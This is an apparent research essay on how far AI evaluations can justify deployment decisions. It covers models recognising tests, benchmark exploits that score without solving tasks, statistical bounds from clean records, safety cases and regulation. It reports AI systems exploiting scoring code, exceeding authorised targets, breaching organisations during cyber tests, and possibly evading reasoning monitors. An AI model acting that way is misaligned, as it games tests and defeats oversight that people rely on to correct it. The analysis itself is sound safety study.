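- **Claude Mythos Preview:** internal readings suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card.
- **Claude Opus 4.8:** stated awareness was higher than in other recent models on one measure and lower on another. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic trusted the first.
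- **Claude Mythos 5:** Anthropic called the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".
- **Claude Sonnet 5:** Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models.
- **GPT-6 Astra:** the model stated its awareness much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the newsletter Transformer, although it wrote out less of its reasoning in general.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

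Recognising a test affects the result only if it changes how the model behaves. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and leave everything else alone. Schoen and colleagues did this by adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. When Anthropic repeated this with Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agreed with the company that awareness was not yet distorting the results much.

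Other studies found small effects or little stated awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models, and in 11 of them stated awareness stayed below 5% in every condition. Excluding the runs with stated awareness did not weaken the study's main finding.

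These results are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without saying so and the studies tested different behaviours. They support the view that awareness of being tested has changed few results so far. But most of the models had no known dangerous tendency that they might have hidden, so the studies provide little evidence about models that do have one.

Awareness of being tested can also make a harmless model look dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. A company that withholds a model after one bad result should therefore check whether the model had recognised the scenario as a simulation.

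### High scores without doing the task

A model that notices how a test works may also find a way to score well without doing the work. In April 2026 a team at Berkeley led by Hao Wang reported an audit of eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, gives the results of an agent that exploited weaknesses in the benchmarks' own software:

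| Benchmarks | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 100% | none |
| A sixth | about 100% | none |
| GAIA | about 98% | none |
| OSWorld | 73% | none |

The audit shows that a perfect score on these benchmarks was not proof of ability. It does not show that the models on public leaderboards had cheated, since the team set out to find weaknesses. Models have also found such shortcuts without being asked, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's time-horizon tests. Buntz cites METR's 2025 finding that on some research-engineering tasks where models could see the scoring code, they exploited it in every run.

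The Berkeley team traces the problem to poor isolation, which testers can fix by keeping the scoring where the agent can't reach it. Testers can also submit an agent that does none of the tasks, because any points it earns reveal a fault in the test. A score of zero doesn't rule out a fault, since a more capable agent might find a weakness that this one missed. Testers therefore still need to read a sample of successful runs to see how the model earned its points.

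### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. Suppose also that a model with the tendency would recognise the test and behave well half the time, and reveal the tendency the other half, while a model without the tendency would always pass.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 50 of these would pass, along with all 900 harmless ones. Of the 950 that passed, 50 would be dangerous, or 5.3%. A clean result would lower the probability from 10% to 5.3%, whereas a test that no model could recognise would have lowered it to zero. In general,

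P(dangerous, given a clean result) = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

where p is the probability before the test and r is the chance that a dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well because of it.

More tests help only if the model recognises some and not others. If recognition is a matter of chance each time, ten clean results are strong evidence when r is 50%. But if the same clue appears in all ten tests, a model that notices it once will notice it every time, and the other nine results add nothing. Starting from 10%, the probabilities are:

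| r | After one clean result | After ten, with recognition independent each time | After ten, with recognition in all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

r depends both on how often a model recognises tests and on how often it then behaves better, so GPT-5.2's near-perfect recognition does not by itself put it in the bottom row. If a dangerous model recognised 99% of tests but behaved better in only a tenth of those, r would be about 10%, and one clean result would lower the probability to 1.1%. People who think test awareness matters little are in effect claiming that models rarely act on it. They may be right about current models, but a model that hid a dangerous tendency well would often behave better when it recognised a test.

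OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement may be real, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects to a similar result, from a test in which OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in a set of hacking exercises. Although Astra never tried to take the shortcut, it had reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs.

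Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, drew the stronger conclusion from its own work that, given the model's higher awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted in Transformer). Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

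### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and used the rates to forecast how often the model would misbehave in real use. On all three of their measures, the model's awareness of being tested in these simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use.

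They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was 21-fold. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

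OpenAI was testing its own method, but it had fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, and it reported the failures. A bigger limitation is that the method can miss rare dangers, since even a million simulated conversations would probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Past conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

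Outsiders rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. Using a public collection from 2023 and 2024, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64% of comparisons. That is better than chance (50%) but a weak basis for a release decision.

The UK's AI Security Institute tried to make invented scenarios more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When they gave four models ordinary programming tasks in this setting, the models could barely tell the resulting records from records of real work. The best model picked the test record out of a pair 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

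The models could still tell from the subject matter that the scenarios offering a chance to sabotage safety research were tests. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but accept that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. They also argue, reasonably, that a model's behaviour in the test is still a fair guide if it would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use.

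Realistic tests can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic then suspended external cyber evaluations.

### Hidden data, internal states and monitoring

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but does little to hide that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's private tests as readily as public ones, because even unfamiliar questions still resemble test questions.

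Developers can also try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2025) did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model then behaved as it did with real users. This is good evidence that the method can work, because the researchers had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for. With an ordinary model, they would not know whether they had suppressed all of its awareness. Heidari and colleagues found that strong adjustments could also damage a model's responses. Outsiders seldom have the access needed to make such adjustments.

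Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem, since models seldom classify real use as a test. Williams and colleagues could discover their 21-fold error only by measuring GPT-5.4 in use, and Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour by monitoring its staff's use of the model.

But many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the models to try. Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has begun. A company can correct a false claim about a web search after release, but it can't undo help that a model has already given to someone building a weapon.

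## What evidence would justify a high-stakes deployment decision

When a mistake cannot be undone after release, the evidence must be gathered before release. The simplest evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. Testers run n independent trials, drawn from the uses the model will actually meet. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

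(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains why 200 legal memos without a broken citation were still consistent with a true rate as high as 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000, Apollo Research's example of a statistical guarantee, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the condition becomes e^(−np) (1 + np) = 0.05, which gives np ≈ 4.74, so testers need about 47,000 trials in total.

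Testers also have to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose they plan 30,000 trials but extend the test to 47,000 if they get one failure, hoping to see no more. A model that actually fails once in 10,000 uses would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, a service with a billion weekly users who each have one conversation a week would produce 100,000 failures a week, or about 5 million a year. The company might accept that if the failure is a clumsy reply, but not if it is working instructions for a nerve agent. Lowering the bound to one failure a week would take 3 billion trials without a failure, which is three weeks of the service's entire traffic.

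The calculation also assumes independent trials. Suppose testers write 100 scenarios and vary each one 300 times, and the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.1. The usual correction for grouped questions divides the 30,000 trials by 1 + 299 × 0.1, or 30.9, leaving the equivalent of about 970 independent trials. The bound is then about 1 in 320. If there are no failures, testers can't estimate the correlation from these trials and have to get it from elsewhere.

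The trials must also represent real use, and they don't if attackers search for the one prompt that works or if the model recognises the tests.

### What aviation does instead

Regulators of large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this for a piece of software would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

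Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that nobody could establish such reliability by testing (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then

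t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, and of another billion at about one in a million. Someone who starts out more confident will calculate higher chances, but most of the assurance then comes from that initial confidence rather than from the tests.

Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs as a shortcut to high reliability. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 uses, all three will fail together once in a billion uses, provided their failures are independent. But in experiments, programmers who worked separately often made mistakes that showed up on the same inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would take as much testing as proving reliability directly.

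AI developers face the same difficulty when they rely on several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, designed so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This is sensible, but OpenAI would need evidence that the layers fail independently before multiplying their failure rates. For example, if a model learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, every monitor that reads the reasoning could miss the same attack.

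Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets no target failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard instead grades software by the worst that could happen if it failed. At the highest grade, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and test each condition that can affect a decision in the code. People who did not write the software check much of this work. Aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, and regulators investigate incidents and can ground aircraft.

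In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed scientifically. A designer who accepts this will build a system whose safety doesn't depend on the software being more reliable than tests can show. AI developers can copy that approach, along with the incident reporting, but they can't trace requirements to code in the same way, because no particular parameter in a neural network implements the requirement not to help an attacker.

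### What drug approval adds

Medicine is a closer comparison in one respect, because regulators will approve a drug that nobody can fully explain, relying on staged trials. Researchers usually begin with a few dozen people to find a safe dose, move on to perhaps a few hundred patients, and then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. Few people take the drug until the earlier results are in.

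Researchers also state in advance which outcome will count as success. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on 55 large trials, mostly of heart treatments, that a US health institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests how much freedom researchers had when they could choose the outcome afterwards. AI developers have the same freedom if they choose their tests or thresholds after seeing the scores. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by fixing its notable levels before it tested Claude Mythos 5.1.

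Trials still miss rare harms. In 1998 American regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after trials in which about 10,000 infants had received it. Within a year, doctors' reports linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, and its maker withdrew it. The trials had produced a few cases, but too few to show whether the vaccine caused them. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

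OpenAI now has something like the staged part of this system. It requires a safety review before each step as a model moves from isolated research to use by staff and then to the public. But the company carries out the reviews itself, and the evidence mostly concerns how the model behaves, not what happens to the people who use it. A developer may also replace a model within weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after approval.

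### Weighing harm against benefit and delay

Neither aviation nor medicine supplies a single failure rate that would be low enough for every AI system. A simple rule is to release a system if

B > p × H × s

where B is the benefit of a typical use, p is the probability of a failure, H is the harm a failure would do, and s is the share of that harm that remains after people have caught or corrected what they can. The highest acceptable failure rate is then B / (H × s). By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes about 3 × H × s / B clean trials. Some invented figures show how widely this varies:

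| Use | Benefit per use | Harm of a failure | Share of harm that remains | Acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails that staff check | $1 | $100 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Sending emails without a check | $1 | $100 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Advising on drug doses, with a pharmacist's check | $10 | $1 million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Advising on drug doses without a check | $10 | $1 million | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
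| Answering anyone's biology questions | $1 | $10 billion | 100% | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

The pharmacist's review reduces the number of trials needed a hundredfold, but only if there is evidence that pharmacists catch 99% of this particular system's errors. Developers could not run the 30 billion trials in the last row. They would instead have to make the harm less likely, such as with filters or restrictions on who can use the model, and then produce evidence that those measures work.

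Delay has a cost too. Another test is worth running if

(chance the model is dangerous) × (chance the test reveals it) × (harm avoided) > benefit lost by waiting

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm, and a month of further tests would expose it 80% of the time. The tests would save $80 million on average, so they are worth running if the month's delay costs $50 million. If the developer could withdraw the model after release and prevent 90% of the harm, the tests would save only $8 million, less than the delay costs, and the developer would do better to release the model and monitor it. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up this option, because it can't recall the copies.

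Delaying deployment may also harm patients. Kenyan clinicians made fewer errors with the checking tool that OpenAI and Penda Health tested, so withholding such a tool for another year would do harm.

This rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death, and many people would want to give the catastrophe more weight. The result also depends on who does the calculation. A developer that counts its own sales as a benefit but leaves out harm to strangers will release too many systems.

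*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a formal rule that an Italian consulting firm uses to decide whether a new version of a client's document-search assistant may replace the old one. The software can promote the new version, block it, send it for human review, or report that it can't be evaluated. Missing results never count as a pass, which is a good principle for any release decision.

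By default, the statistical part of the gate blocks a new version if there is at least an 80% probability that its pass rate is more than 3 points worse, and requires a review at 50%. A version with a 45% probability of being that much worse would pass this part without review. In simulations where the new version was worse, the full-strength settings let it through in 22% to 35% of cases, compared with 29% to 42% for a simpler gate. That risk may be tolerable for a search assistant that the client can switch back the next day. For a release that nobody can reverse, the gate should require strong evidence that the new version is not worse.

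### What laws and frameworks now require

The main documents differ both in the evidence they require and in who decides whether it is good enough.

| Document | Evidence | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Valid and reproducible evaluations, and a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; then the European Commission's AI Office |
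| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | A published safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of the assessment of catastrophic risk | The developer; the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
| NIST AI 800-2 (2026 draft) | A stated purpose and construct, estimates of uncertainty, and suitably limited claims | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
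| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from abilities above set thresholds | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group and under the oversight of a board committee |
| Proposed AI Assurance Levels (2026) | Four levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception | Independent auditors |

The European code covers the quality of tests in the most detail. Developers that sign it agree to consider internal validity (whether the test supports its own result), external validity and reproducibility when they evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could submit equally rigorous evidence and accept different levels of risk.

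California's law relies on disclosure. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to report serious incidents, but not to commission an independent audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles both the Californian and the European rules. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for California, separate from its own scaling policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees a drawback in this separation, describing the two documents as one submission for the law and another "for real".

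*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on NIST's AI 800-2 guidance until the end of March, and the guidance was still a draft in June. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST asks testers to state how people will use the results and whether a benchmark measures an ability directly or is a proxy for it, and warns that a model with internet access during a test may be able to look up the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the agency to consider research on the reliability of AI agents. A buyer could use the draft as a checklist, but it doesn't set a level of evidence at which a release becomes acceptable.

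Developers' own frameworks partly specify the evidence needed for deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early versions set thresholds for dangerous abilities, required tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities, and named conditions for halting development or deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" abilities also needs them during development. But in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) looked mainly at the first version of Anthropic's framework and found no rigorous justification for the specific numbers used as thresholds. She also pointed out that developers need to be accountable for wrongly classifying a dangerous model as safe.

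Outside auditors could address the second complaint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed the assurance levels in the table because "audited" can describe anything from reading a company's documents to inspecting its systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation requiring independent audits of risk assessments. The difficulty is specifying a risk report that an uncooperative company could not game, as thezvi notes.

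On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Outsiders will get less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, but they will have far more to work with than a list of scores.

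### How a safety case works

Apollo's four claims resemble parts of a safety case. Anthropic uses the UK AI Security Institute's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Here is a small safety case for an online shop that wants an AI assistant to issue refunds.

1. **Claim.** The assistant will not pay out more than £10,000 in wrongful refunds in any month.
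2. **Argument.** The shop's payment system stops the assistant after £300 of refunds a day. Even if every refund were wrong, a 31-day month would cost £9,300.
3. **Evidence.** Engineers have tried to exceed the limit and failed. They have also checked that the assistant's account has no permission to change it.
4. **Remaining weakness.** The assistant might persuade a manager to raise the limit. The shop therefore requires two people to approve any change, and someone outside the project tests whether they follow the rule.

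The argument relies on a simple payment limit that engineers can check thoroughly, not on the assistant's benchmark scores, so the claim would hold even if the model were worse than anyone thought.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) identifies four kinds of argument a developer could make for deploying a system. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, as in the shop, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, developers might eventually defer to AI advisers that have earned trust. Benchmarks can help most with the argument from inability, which becomes weaker as models improve. Trustworthiness is even harder to argue, because a clean test result is weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. Controls like the shop's refund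 limit can't restrict what someone does with dangerous information after reading it.

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls an "aspirational north star". The company admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

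OpenAI's proposal covers the model's alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would track how often models recognise tests and would set levels that block further training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

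By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. A central system checks each job's authorisation and can stop the job within 35 seconds. But the September guidelines apply only to training, so they do not specify what evidence would justify releasing a model.

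Critics doubt that a safety case can be complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi says that fully adopting OpenAI's list would be a great improvement, but he worries about relying on a list of risks because the danger may be one that nobody listed. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and would give the board and technical staff a veto.

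A safety case can also merely confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. OpenAI's guidelines call for dissenting opinions before a training run, which may help, but the managers who can veto the run work for the company that wants it to go ahead.

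These are good reasons to have outsiders challenge a safety case, but they don't justify going back to relying on scores alone. Scores depend on the same hidden assumptions, and they come without an argument that readers could examine to find them.

### Who has to prove what

Much of the evidence about powerful models is inconclusive, so the deployment decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. In the trial with biology novices, for example, AI could have multiplied the chance of success by anything from 0.74 to 2.62. If the developer had to show that its model less than doubles a novice's chances, the release would be blocked, because that range includes 2. If a regulator instead had to show that the model helps at all, the release would go ahead, because the range also includes 1.

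Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that governments should base AI policy on scientific evidence and also use policy to produce more of it. They recommend incentives for testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for faults. Good evidence matters because weak evidence can lead to rules that cost a great deal and protect nobody, or that favour the companies best able to comply.

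Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply to a stricter form of this view in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence should guide policy, but warn that a high standard of proof can become a reason for endless delay, as it did when tobacco companies called for more research on smoking. The evidence is also skewed, because companies decide much of what outsiders can study and familiar harms are easier to document than unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules that require developers to register models, document risks and give outside researchers access.

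The two sides agree that governments should make developers produce and share more evidence. They disagree more about what to do in the meantime. Disclosure rules are cheap and easy to repeal, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. A ban on a useful product needs stronger evidence, unless the harm the ban might prevent is very large and permanent.

A possible compromise is to agree on the response before the evidence comes in. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments in which a developer names a dangerous ability and the safeguards that must be ready if a model turns out to have it. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. But the commitment never takes effect if an unreliable test misses the ability, so these commitments work better when an inconclusive result also triggers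 the safeguards, as it did for several releases in 2025.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers, including OpenAI, to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests defining this threshold with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations.

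Perplexity, like the loss in scaling laws, is easy to forecast but doesn't show which dangerous abilities a model has. It could still trigger more scrutiny, because for that it only has to give a warning early enough. OpenAI wants common standards partly because its own pause in September hurt it while rivals carried on. It has not proposed giving the decision to a regulator. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the standards OpenAI proposed earlier would not automatically require licences or government approval before release.

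It is reasonable to put most of the burden of proof on developers when the harm would be severe and irreversible, because they hold the models and data and can run tests that outsiders can't. A regulator could require much less evidence from a company whose customers can check the product and return it.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

| Decision | Evidence proposed | Do current benchmarks supply it? |
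|---|---|---|
| Choose which version of a model to develop further | A comparison on the same questions, with error bars | Mostly, if the gap is larger than the error |
| Buy a tool whose output staff will check | A short trial on the buyer's own work | Partly; they help to draw up a shortlist |
| Let a system act without review in one limited job | Hundreds or thousands of representative trials, firm limits on what it can do, and monitoring | No, but the buyer can run the trials |
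| Offer medical or legal advice to the public | Trials with real users, outcomes fixed beforehand, and surveillance after release | No |
| Withhold a model | One serious failure that testers can reproduce in realistic conditions | Sometimes; red-teaming and monitoring find more |
| Release a general-purpose model that the developer can withdraw | Staged release, tests based on real conversations, tested safeguards, and outside evaluators | Only a small part |
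| Release a model that could help cause mass casualties, or publish its weights | A safety case that independent experts have challenged, including trials of how much the current model helps people and, where the developer keeps control, tests of its safeguards | No; a high score can show that more caution is needed, but a low one cannot establish safety |
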